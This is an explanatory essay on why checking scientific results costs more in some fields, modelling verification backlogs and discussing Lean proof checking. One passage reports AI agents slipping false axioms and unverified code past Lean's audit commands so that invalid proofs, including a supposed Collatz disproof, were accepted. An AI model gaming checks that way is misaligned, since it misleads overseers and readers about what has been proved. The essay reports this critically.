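# Uneven costs of checking results across the sciences, and where unchecked results accumulate

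## What it takes to check a scientific result

Verification, or checking, is any procedure that gives evidence about whether a scientific result is correct without relying on the claimant's word. All sciences depend on it, but the effort it takes varies widely. A computer can confirm some mathematical results in under a second, while a biologist may need months to test a claim about cells and a physician may need years to test one about patients. These differences matter more now that artificial intelligence (AI) produces proofs, programs, hypotheses and candidate drugs much faster than people did, because the capacity to check them has not grown as fast.

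Factoring a large number is about as cheap to check as a hard problem gets. From 1991 onwards the company RSA published challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gave the two 135-digit factors of one of them, a number of 270 digits. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about 30 processor-years of computing. Anyone who doubts the answer can multiply the two factors and compare the product with the challenge number. How the factors came to light makes no difference. About two weeks earlier the engineer Eric Lu had posted a factor of a smaller challenge number, RSA-260, and had explained the method only with a remark, perhaps a joke, about pencil and paper. One division on a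 calculator was enough to confirm it, as Hall (2026) pointed out in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

A claim that some diet prolongs life is among the slowest to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of eating only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits people in general. Investigators would have to recruit many volunteers, get some of them to keep to the diet, and wait until enough of them had fallen ill or died to compare the groups. Even then, the answer would be a difference between two averages, with a margin of error.

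### Cost, latency, decisiveness and parallel checks

The factorisation is easy to verify and the diet is hard to verify, but these labels combine several properties. One is checking cost, which is the money, expert time and equipment needed for one check of one claim. Another is latency, which is the time from starting a check to having its answer, however much money is available. The two often diverge. A culture of slow-growing bacteria may cost almost nothing but take weeks to grow, while a large computation may be very expensive but finish overnight if its owner rents enough machines.

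Even when each check takes a long time, a field can get many answers in a year by running checks side by side. A laboratory whose test takes six months can finish a thousand tests a year if it has room for five hundred at once. The resources these checks share then limit how many can run at once. In medicine, those resources include patients. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that AI could make the shortage of patients worse, because the more narrowly a treatment targets a type of patient, the fewer people can take part in a study of it. Expert attention is another shared resource. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, observes that an author works out the structure of an argument once, while every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct that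 structure.

The remaining property is decisiveness, how far a completed check settles the question. It has the symbol κ (kappa) and runs from just above 0, for a check that settles hardly anything, to 1, for one that settles the question fully. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, warn against equating "easy to verify" with "cheap to verify", and combine cost and decisiveness in a single figure, the effective checking cost:

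C_eff = c/κ

where c is the checking cost. Some invented numbers show what the division does. Suppose two experts each spend 200 hours, spread over several months, refereeing a long proof. Then c is 400 hours, and if κ is 0.95 the effective cost is about 421 hours. Suppose also that a small study of a food supplement takes 60 hours but has a κ of only 0.1. Its effective cost is 600 hours. The study is less than a sixth of the price of the refereeing, and yet it is the more expensive way to settle a question.

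One way to explain the division by κ is to suppose that each attempt at a check settles the question with probability κ, independently of the others. It then takes 1/κ attempts on average to get an answer. The supplement needs ten studies on average, because a small study may find a benefit by luck, miss a real one, or reflect some peculiarity of the people who took part. The proof needs little more than one attempt, because each step either follows or doesn't, and an expert who finds a gap can show it to anyone.

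This reading also shows where the formula is too optimistic. Repeating a check helps only if the repeats do not share a flaw. You and colleagues give the case of a simulation that takes few resources to run but fails to capture the real mechanism; running it a hundred more times would not reduce the doubt. The formula also omits latency, so of two checks with the same effective cost, one may take a week and the other a decade. Nobody has an instrument for measuring κ, so the formula is better suited to comparing kinds of check than to estimating the cost of a particular one.

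### Kinds of check and what each can establish

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, describe verification as validating a hypothesis against scientific knowledge, which may take the form of axioms or data. Proof checking relies on axioms alone. A referee, or a computer program called a proof assistant, checks whether the conclusion follows from stated axioms by permitted steps. A proof that passes settles the statement as written. Other sciences cannot simply borrow this method because, as *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) argues, only mathematics derives its theories from axioms fixed in advance. Physics has no such agreed list, and Cornelio and colleagues note that its theories of quantum mechanics and gravity are inconsistent with each other.

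Testing means trying the thing itself, such as a program on chosen inputs or a catalyst in a reactor. A pass shows that it works under the conditions tried, and whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to conclude. A few runs can show that a program does its job, but showing that it has no security holes may take an exhaustive formal analysis or a full audit. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives this as an example of a product being easier to make than to check.

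For a result from a data analysis, the easiest check is often computational reproduction, which means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether it produces the reported numbers. This catches slips and invented figures but not bad data, since it reuses the same data. It also depends on what the original researchers release. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research, most of them in computing. They found that code had been released for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

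Replication goes further by repeating a study with new data or new material to see whether the result recurs. Cornelio and colleagues mention the claim that some organisms build arsenic into their biochemistry, which other laboratories wasted years of effort trying and failing to replicate. A failed replication is less clear-cut than a failed proof, because the original result may be wrong, the second team may have made a mistake, or the two laboratories may have differed in some way that nobody recorded.

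The randomised trial is the standard check for claims about what a treatment does to people. Investigators randomly assign volunteers to receive the treatment or not, so that the two groups are similar on average in everything else. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is probably the cause. Existing medical records are far cheaper to use, but Tomašev and colleagues explain that they establish only correlations and reflect only what happened under past conditions. Simulations let researchers intervene at will, but only in a simplified model of the world. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using both records and simulations to decide which hypotheses deserve an experiment.

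All of these procedures assess whether a claim is correct, which is a separate question from whether it is new or important. Ma suggests that a reviewer can often make a first guess at novelty and importance from an abstract and a knowledge of the field, while judging correctness requires following the argument through its evidence and assumptions. An AI model's opinion of its own output is the weakest of these checks. Ding and colleagues rank it last, and cite the developers of ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, who found that the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct chemical results from flawed ones when evaluating them.

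### Producing an answer and checking it

Many problems take much less work to check than to solve, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Other problems take about as much work to check as to solve, because the natural way to check an answer, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers, is to repeat the calculation. Checking can also take longer than the original work, as when someone checks every factual statement in an essay. Wei places many scientific hypotheses, including some about diet, in this last group.

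*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that people can safely use an AI-generated proof or predicted protein structure without understanding how the system arrived at it, provided they can verify the outcome. The danger arises when people can make things they cannot yet check, as when chemists synthesised thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

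Wei notes that preparation can widen the gap. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and good test cases let a programmer check a submitted program without reading every line. Someone has to prepare the key or the test cases first, but later checks can reuse them.

The asymmetry matters for AI because in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checking procedure scores each one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of attempt that scored well. A week yields about 600 million scores if each check takes a second and a thousand can run at once, but if a check takes three years, training has to wait that long for the first score. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI is easier to train on a task the easier its answers are to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verification is easy when people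 agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and answers can score better or worse rather than just pass or fail. Three of these conditions correspond to latency, parallel checking and decisiveness.

The "law" is a rule of thumb. Wei supports it by observing that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers proposed for it, and that most of these are easy to check. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular, so hardly anyone was measuring AI on the tasks that would test the law. The mechanism is a better argument for the law, and the pattern of discoveries fits it. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, find that AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest in code, mathematics, algorithm design and simulation-heavy science,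 where checks are quick and automatic. They contrast these with biology, drugs and materials, where the standard of success may be clear but it takes a long time to learn whether a result meets it. Even in the fields where checking is easy, training of this kind usually scores only the final answer, and Cornelio and colleagues point to studies in which models reached correct answers by incorrect steps.

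If the law is roughly right, AI output should grow first in fields where results are easy to check. Unchecked results can build up even in those fields if new claims arrive faster than people can check them. A field with slow checks may still keep up if it produces few new claims.

The law, however, concerns how readily AI learns to give correct answers, not how many answers it gives. A language model can write a hypothesis about ageing as quickly as a conjecture about prime numbers. Where checks are slow, the model has had less feedback to learn from, so more of its proposals will probably be wrong, and a laboratory would have to test more of them to find one that holds up. Ma adds that the work of producing a plausible paper used to filter out some unreliable research, and that AI has weakened this filter without making checking comparably easier.

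### Ideation, search and validation

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, divides research into three stages. Ideation is coming up with hypotheses and choosing which to pursue. Search is looking for the best candidate solution, such as the most promising catalyst among a near-infinite number of possible molecules. Validation is testing whether the idea or candidate holds up in reality. Its central claim is that AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, have so far sped up ideation and search much more than validation.

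Its leading example involves the microbiologist José Penadés, whose laboratory at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The top one was the laboratory's own unpublished hypothesis, that the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. According to the essay, the insight would have saved the team years. It might well have, but Penadés could recognise the right answer at once only because the team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that received the same five explanations at the start would still have had to test them.

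In an essay, Google DeepMind describes a widening validation gap in most disciplines. It treats mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions, because there a computer can carry out the validation too. Even so, Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a system for writing proofs, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. For other disciplines, the company favours investment in automated laboratories but concedes that they "cannot rush nature's clock", since cells still need time to grow and reactions time to finish. The company sells AI and has an interest in describing its agents as prolific, and the essay measures neither the output of ideas nor the delay in testing them. Researchers elsewhere have the same worry, though. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that without enough experimental work, more computing power may cause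 insufficiently tested hypotheses to accumulate.

Tomašev et al., who also work at Google DeepMind, expect progress to be "highly jagged", with computationally checkable fields moving ahead. They predict that without deep changes, automated ideation will only move the backlog of unchecked claims to the laboratory bench. This is one version of a broader claim that unchecked results will concentrate in the sciences where checking is slowest, which include those where a mistake does the most harm. Whether this happens depends on how quickly new claims arrive in each field and how long they take to check. You et al. express this balance as verification pressure, the amount of checking that new claims require divided by the amount a field can do.

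## A simple model of how a backlog forms

You and colleagues build verification pressure from three quantities. The claim rate R is the number of claims a field produces in a given time. The effective checking cost C_eff is again checking cost divided by decisiveness. The checking capacity B is the amount of decisive checking the field can do in the same time, counting reviewers' hours, their expertise and outside help such as replications. The pressure is then

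Λ = R × C_eff / B

At Λ = 0.5 half the capacity stands idle. At Λ = 5 the claims demand five times what is available.

You and colleagues had journals and conferences in mind, but the same ratio works for a group of laboratories or hospitals. They assume that a field checks everything if it can and otherwise works at full capacity, so that the share of claims it checks is

q = min(1, 1/Λ)

The remaining claims pile up at a rate of R(1 − q). You and colleagues do not track this backlog, but its growth follows from their formula. When Λ is above 1, R(1 − q) is the rate at which claims arrive minus the rate at which the field can check them. A field with spare capacity can therefore absorb more claims without a backlog until it reaches capacity, after which every additional claim adds to the backlog.

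In practice, delays begin before that point, because claims arrive in bursts and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest textbook queue, with one checker and random variation in both arrivals and checking times, the average wait before a check begins equals the average time for one check when Λ = 0.5, and is nine times that when Λ = 0.9.

### Two invented fields

A hypothetical branch of mathematics produces 1,000 proofs a month. Each takes five expert hours to check, and the referees have 10,000 hours a month between them. Checking every proof takes 5,000 hours, so Λ is 0.5 and the referees keep up. If AI then raises output tenfold, checking every proof takes 50,000 hours and Λ rises to 5. The referees can check only 2,000 of the 10,000 proofs that arrive each month, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a month.

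In a hypothetical branch of medicine, researchers propose 100 candidate treatments a year. Hospitals have the money, staff and patients to start 50 trials a year, and each trial takes six years. Measured in trials, Λ is 2, so the backlog was already growing by 50 candidates a year before AI arrived. With ten times as many candidates, Λ is 20, one candidate in twenty gets a trial, and the backlog grows by 950 a year.

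| Field | New claims | Claims it can check | Λ | Share checked (q) | Backlog growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 1,000 a month | 2,000 a month | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| Proofs, tenfold output | 10,000 a month | 2,000 a month | 5 | 0.2 | 8,000 a month |
| Trials | 100 a year | 50 a year | 2 | 0.5 | 50 a year |
| Trials, tenfold output | 1,000 a year | 50 a year | 20 | 0.05 | 950 a year |

Mathematics has the much larger problem when measured by the number of claims. It adds 96,000 unchecked proofs a year, about a hundred times the number of untested treatments.

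Medicine has the larger backlog when measured by waiting time. After one year at the higher rate, the referees would need four years to clear their backlog, even if they received no more proofs. The hospitals would need 19 years to start the 950 waiting trials, and six more to finish the last of them. If a field takes claims in order of arrival, each year at pressure Λ adds Λ − 1 years to the wait for a new claim.

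The stakes are harder to measure. Unchecked proofs accumulate about a hundred times as fast as untested treatments, so medicine's backlog matters more only if an average untested treatment matters more than a hundred times as much as an average unchecked proof. This is easy to believe when comparing a drug for a common disease with a lemma that few people will read, but less obvious when the proof concerns an encryption scheme that banks rely on. The prediction that unchecked results will concentrate in the slowest sciences could therefore be true by one measure and false by another, even with the same numbers.

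### What extra capacity cannot shorten

Suppose the hospitals expanded until they could start 1,000 trials a year. Λ would fall to 1 and the backlog would stop growing, but each trial would still take six years to produce a result. About 6,000 trials would therefore be under way at any moment, all of treatments not yet known to be effective.

Even with unlimited capacity, the number of claims awaiting an answer cannot settle below the claim rate multiplied by the latency. If checking a proof takes a week, this minimum is about 2,300 proofs in the mathematical field. With ample capacity in both fields, medicine would therefore have more unchecked claims than mathematics even by simple count, although it produces less than a hundredth as many claims.

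The wait is longer still when one check has to follow another. Tomašev and colleagues note that many discoveries consist of long chains of smaller hypotheses, each requiring validation. If the design of each trial depends on the result of the one before, three six-year trials take 18 years. Extra places would let hospitals run more of these chains at once, but each chain would take just as long.

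Latency can also reduce capacity. The hospitals in the example can start 50 trials every year. If they had only 50 places in total, each trial would occupy its place for six years, and about eight trials a year could start. With 1,000 candidates a year, Λ would be 120 instead of 20. Applying the formula therefore requires knowing whether a field's limit is on checks started per year or on checks running at once, since a survey that only counted "50 trial places" could get Λ wrong by a factor of six.

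### Cheap generation and costly checking

The tenfold rise in the example is arbitrary, but there is an economic argument for expecting claims to outrun checks. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. They set the cost of automation equal to the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves this cost. For verification they propose

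cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the feedback latency, or the time until the true outcome shows itself, and S is the expert's stock of experience. Feedback latency runs from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for an investment in a young company. Computing power does not appear in the formula, so the two costs drift apart as computers improve. The difference between the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to verify is what Catalini, Hui and Wu call the measurability gap.

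The formula multiplies a wage by a waiting time, which looks odd because nobody pays a statistician to watch a trial for six years. The justification is that the expert remains liable for as long as an error could go undetected. This fits an investor who is liable for losses better than a researcher who can work on other studies in the meantime. The formula also combines the cost of checking with latency, which money cannot shorten. It does account for one way around latency, since S represents an experienced expert's ability to sometimes foresee how a slow test will turn out. But such experts are expensive, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive even as it gets faster.

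*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about wages. It models an AI system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on what it has kept. If the system checks every candidate, the number it can process is the budget divided by the combined cost of generating and checking one. With a budget of $1 million, $1 to generate a candidate and $99 to check it, the system can process 10,000 candidates. Making generation free raises that to about 10,100, while halving the cost of checking raises it to about 19,800. When checking costs far more than generation, checking throughput limits discovery, and a cheaper or faster generator barely helps unless it also produces better candidates.

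As a field uses up its easier discoveries, a growing share of what passes a cheap but less reliable check is wrong. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a "contamination trap". Suppose 100 of the 10,000 candidates are genuine discoveries, and the check passes all of these along with 1% of the wrong ones. About half of what passes is then wrong. Later, when only 10 in 10,000 are genuine, the same check passes about 100 wrong candidates for every 10 right ones. A field in this position needs more decisive checks as it advances, and those usually cost more. The model leaves out latency, so it covers how many discoveries a budget buys but not how soon they come.

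### Recognition and truth

While claims wait to be checked, journals still have to choose papers and universities have to choose whom to hire. They rely on easy-to-obtain proxies, such as a benchmark score or a referee's impression. You et al. work out how much this weakens the link between recognition and scientific value.

They give each paper a true value T. A check reveals T exactly, while a proxy gives T + Δ, where Δ is an error that averages zero across papers and has nothing to do with T. They then write the paper's score as

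S = qT + (1 − q)(T + Δ) = T + (1 − q)Δ

How closely recognition tracks truth is the correlation between S and T, which comes to

ρ = (1 + (1 − q)²r)^(−1/2)

Here r is the variance of the proxy errors divided by the variance of true value among papers. A correlation of ρ = 1 means that scores rank papers exactly by true value. A field that checks everything has ρ = 1 however bad its proxies are. In the mathematical field after the tenfold rise, q is 0.2. If proxy errors there vary as much as true value does (r = 1), ρ is 0.78.

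You et al. expect r to grow over time in many fields. As a subject matures, the real differences between papers shrink, so the same amount of noise hides more of them. Competition can also add noise, because when researchers try many variants and report the best one, its result is often due to luck.

There is a slip in the derivation. You and colleagues introduce q as the probability that reviewers check a given paper, but their score formula averages the two kinds of score within every paper. At q = 0.2, each paper gets a score that is one fifth check and four fifths proxy, and the averaging shrinks every proxy error by a fifth. If reviewers instead check some papers and not others, a fifth of the papers have no proxy error and the rest have all of it. The variance of the errors across papers is then (1 − q) times the variance of Δ, rather than (1 − q)² times, and the correlation is

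ρ = (1 + (1 − q)r)^(−1/2)

For q = 0.2 and r = 1, this gives 0.75 instead of 0.78. The difference is much larger in one of the paper's illustrations, where half the claims are checked and r = 5. There the correlation drops from 0.67 to 0.53.

The correction matters most to anyone using the formula to decide how much checking a field needs. Keeping ρ at 0.9 with r = 1 requires checking 52% of a field's claims under the original formula and 77% under the corrected one. For the mathematicians with 10,000 proofs a month, this raises the refereeing needed from about 25,800 hours to about 38,300. The correction strengthens the argument of You and colleagues, since partial checking protects recognition less well than they calculated.

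### When careful work stops paying

So far the researchers have behaved the same way however few checks there are. You and colleagues also ask what happens when they respond to the odds. A researcher divides one unit of effort between careful work, e, and making the paper look good to whoever judges it by proxies, 1 − e. The payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f(e) is the return on careful work, which rises with effort but by less and less, and γ is how well polishing pays when nobody checks. The researcher shifts effort towards care until a little more of it would earn no more than polishing does. If even the first bit of careful work earns no more than polishing, that is, if

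(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0)

then the best choice is to do none at all.

For example, suppose the return on each additional unit of careful effort falls steadily from 1 at e = 0 to zero at e = 1. With γ = 0.9, a researcher in a field that checks everything puts all effort into careful work. At q = 0.2, the careful share falls to 28%. If AI writing tools then raise γ to 1.25, the careful share falls to zero.

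Neither r nor ρ appears in the condition. You et al. conclude that a field's good reputation offers no protection, because it reflects a time when checks were common. This conclusion seems right, if limited. A journal could keep publishing sound work for a while after the reasons for doing it had gone, and readers could not tell from past issues that those reasons had gone.

You and colleagues go further and call the collapse a mathematical inevitability if capacity stays fixed while claims and the ease of imitation both grow exponentially. The growth in ease of imitation is essential because (1 − q)γ can never exceed γ, however large the backlog. If polishing always has a lower payoff than the first bit of careful work, some careful work survives even when nobody checks anything. In the example with γ = 0.9, careful work would be 10% of effort. Nobody has measured γ in a real field. The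 payoff also leaves out the wish to be right and the penalty for being caught. They suggest adding such a penalty through random audits of accepted papers, which could deter weak work even at a low audit rate.

### Choosing checks at random

The formula for q assumes that claims are chosen for checking at random, but You et al. acknowledge that real committees choose more deliberately. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) describes the usual alternative, in which a low-effort, unreliable screen of the whole pool is used to select the few candidates that will get an accurate check.

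Screening changes which proofs are in the backlog, but not how many. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly proofs are important. Checking 2,000 at random would cover about 200 of the important ones. If a screen put 600 of them in its top 2,000, the same referees would check three times as many important proofs and still leave 8,000 proofs unchecked. The random model therefore overstates what a field loses when q is low, provided the field has a screen that works.

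AI may be weakening the screens. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that among manuscripts written with the help of language models, more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of later publication. The pattern was the reverse among manuscripts that people wrote alone. An editor who took polished prose as a sign of quality would therefore choose worse than at random among manuscripts written with language models.

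### Holding capacity fixed

The examples also kept B constant while R grew. This is more realistic when AI lets the same researchers write more papers than when the number of researchers grows, because new researchers can also review. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of academic publishing, a growing population of researchers submitted many more papers but also supplied more reviewers. After ten simulated years, each active reviewer wrote 2.07 reviews, slightly fewer than the 2.25 in the baseline. Growth in the number of reviewers may also explain how the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has coped so far. According to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), its submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, by which time it had more than 20,000 reviewers.

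A field can also check more results by checking each one less thoroughly. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that if researchers produce k times as many manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays the same, the checking available per manuscript falls to about 1/k. The mathematicians could spend one hour on each of their 10,000 proofs instead of the necessary five hours on each of 2,000. Their records would then show no backlog, but one hour on a proof that needs five may reveal little about whether it is correct, and the unchecked claims would be mixed in with the checked ones without any label to distinguish them.

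Reviewing capacity might even shrink. Achim models peer review as a market in which reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more knowledge. Researchers know how good their own work is, but an editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious the project appears. As long as ambitious projects are hard to produce, scope helps the editor tell strong researchers from weak ones. When AI makes such projects easier, weak researchers can imitate strong ones, and the editor has to demand ever broader projects to distinguish them. Broader projects take longer to review. Past a certain point, reviewers' time establishes less knowledge, so they volunteer less of it. Both capacity and verified knowledge then stop growing or fall, even though the editor is making the best possible decisions. If the editor could observe quality directly, making research easier would not reduce either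 one.

This is a theoretical result, and the evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is mixed. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the period covered, which implies about the same number of reviews. That looks more like fixed capacity than shrinking capacity. Reviewing capacity may shrink more slowly if fewer people are trained. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns of a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the routine work that turns beginners into experts, so that fewer people later have the experience to check anything difficult.

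The assumption of fixed capacity distorts long extrapolations the most. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) uses measurements from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how long a task AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. This length had doubled every seven months, and more recently every four. Mo holds human checking capacity constant and concludes that the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The arithmetic is sound, since five years contain about eight doublings of seven months or fifteen of four. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports later METR figures, with a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. With these figures, the same method gives a range of about 640 to 16,000.

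But these figures do not measure scientific claims. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains, the METR figure is the time a professional would need for the software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. A system that can handle a task twice as long may produce one larger result rather than two. The range is also very sensitive to changes in checking capacity. If that capacity doubled every year, Mo's gap would grow by a factor of about 8 to 1,000 instead. The upper end is still large, but the lower end is smaller than the tenfold rise in the invented fields.

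### Claims that nobody needs to check

In the model, every unchecked claim counts as a shortfall, though many would not be worth checking even if checking took little effort. Lewandowsky and Oberauer tested this with a simulated community of psychologists in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020). In each run, the community carried out 100 studies from a pool in which 9% of possible experiments would reveal a real effect. Under one policy, researchers replicated every significant result before publishing it. Under the other, they published immediately, and the community replicated only the findings that attracted interest, roughly the top tenth by citations.

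Both policies found the same number of real effects that anyone cared about. Replicating everything took about ten more experiments, or around 10% of the total effort. When a good theory guided the research, it took nearly 40% more, because more results were significant and had to be replicated. The extra work went into findings that nobody would have used. However, the simulation counts only the effort spent on experiments, not the harm done when people act on a false finding before anyone replicates it. That omission matters less in much of psychology than in medicine.

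*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that an unresolved result becomes a liability when someone uses it in a further claim or a decision. It holds that delay alone does no damage and that trying to verify everything would halt research. By this standard, an unchecked proof in an archive is harmless until later papers cite it.

Checking only the results that matter would prevent a backlog in just one of the two invented fields. If only a tenth of the 10,000 monthly proofs ever matter to anyone, and the referees can tell which, the demand falls back to 5,000 hours and Λ to 0.5, so the referees have time to spare. If only a tenth of the 1,000 candidate treatments deserve a trial, Λ falls from 20 to 2, but the hospitals can still test only half of the treatments worth testing, and each answer takes six years.

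## Mathematical proofs and what machine checking leaves over

In the invented version of mathematics, each proof took an expert five hours to check. Real mathematicians can now hand much of that work to a proof assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean, which has its own formal language for proofs. Mathematics developed a backlog in 2026, after OpenAI began to publish proofs by the hundred, even though it should be the science least prone to one because running a finished proof through Lean takes almost no effort.

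### How a proof assistant works

A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement followed by a formal proof. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), uses the irrationality of the square root of 2 as an example. The statement fits on one line:

```
theorem sqrt2_irrational : ¬ ∃ q : ℚ, q * q = 2
```

The claim comes after the name and the colon. The symbols ¬ ∃ mean "there is no", q : ℚ means that q is a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers), and the rest means that q times q equals 2.

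A proof's author, human or AI, can write out each step or use small programs, known as tactics, to fill in the routine ones. Lean turns the result into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules. If the author leaves a gap by typing the keyword "sorry", Lean reports the theorem as unproved. Because the kernel checks everything afresh, a proof that passes establishes its statement without anyone having to read it, even if the tactics or the AI model were unreliable.

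Machine checking is stricter than refereeing because Lean does not accept an assertion in place of a proof. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had experts grade four AI systems' solutions to ten research problems, written in ordinary mathematical prose. The referees often found that the solutions gave routine steps in meticulous detail but left out the hardest one, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments".

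A reader still has to check the statement itself. If someone had typed ℤ, the symbol for the whole numbers, in place of ℚ, the statement would still be true and very easy to prove, since 1 × 1 is too small and 2 × 2 is too large. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't show whether the square root of 2 is a fraction. The reader also has to know what each symbol stands for. Here that is easy, because ℚ and the multiplication sign have standard definitions that Lean users have relied on for years.

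Real formal statements contain such slips. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) compares three formal versions of a school problem in which a * b means a^b + b^a and the task is to show that 2 * 6 = 100. Two versions define the operation for all positive whole numbers and then require the value of 2 * 6. The third requires only a proof that 2^6 + 6^2 = 100, which is true but omits most of the problem, because its writer had already made the substitution.

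The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe how AI agents got false axioms and unverified code past the commands that audit a Lean proof. One false axiom is enough to prove anything. Lean accepted several invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving and tripling numbers, and independent checkers also missed the error. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that Lean only hides the need for trust under layers of software. However, failures like these are unusually easy to repair. Although nobody can recheck a century of refereed papers by computer, a computer can run every stored proof through the kernel again once someone has fixed the bug, and the proofs that relied on the bug will fail.

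### Three layers of verification

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three properties that people often conflate when they call a proof verified. Derivational validity means that the conclusion follows from the axioms. The kernel checks this, and the effort required is falling towards zero. Representational fidelity, or statement fidelity, means that the formal statement and all the definitions behind it capture what the original question meant. An expert has to judge this, and each judgement takes about as long however many results arrive. Epistemic significance means that the result is new and matters, which a research community works out over time. Kallel and El Louadi expect that burden to grow with the number of claims.

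Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could ever take over judging whether a formal statement faithfully expresses an informal question. A program can compare one formal text with another. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, someone would first have to write the question down formally, and the same doubt would then apply to the new version. This repeats until a person decides that some formal text means what mathematicians mean. They take the argument from James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about software can relate a program to its specification, but not to what a physical machine will do.

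The argument rules out a proof of fidelity, but not evidence for it. A language model can read both texts and list the differences, though it may overlook one, as a person may. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that translates published mathematics into Lean and uses a separate AI reviewer for this purpose. The reviewer works from a checklist of recurrent mistakes, such as moving part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions. This makes the theorem easier to prove because it assumes some of what it was supposed to show.

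Some mismatches are so subtle that careful people miss them. Kallel and El Louadi cite Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture on how densely equal spheres can fill space. The density inside a ball of radius r was supposed to be at most π/√18 + c/r, with the same number c for every arrangement of spheres. In 2017 a reader noticed that the argument allowed c to differ from one arrangement to the next. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a number c".

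Other mismatches come from conditions that mathematicians take for granted. A formal benchmark problem based on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, about which shapes count as spheres, left out the Hausdorff condition. This condition requires any two distinct points to have surroundings that do not overlap, and most geometers would consider it part of what "manifold" means. *h1* (2026), which describes an AI system for proving theorems, reports that the problem's statement was false without the condition and that refuting it had no bearing on the real conjecture. A correction has since restored the condition and added a Lean proof that the old version was false.

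That problem came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) classifies unfaithful statements by the source of the error. The translator may have misread a clear text, filled in a vague one badly, or faithfully translated a text that didn't say what its author intended. AI systems attempt the problems periodically, and the maintainers revise a statement when an attempt exposes a flaw. Unlike a reader's audit, this method needs no expert until an attempt turns up a possible flaw, but it finds only flaws that make a problem easier to prove or refute.

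### OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. Their topics include sphere packing, group theory and the closest vector problem, which matters for quantum-resistant encryption. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens its model needed to find all ten solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result.

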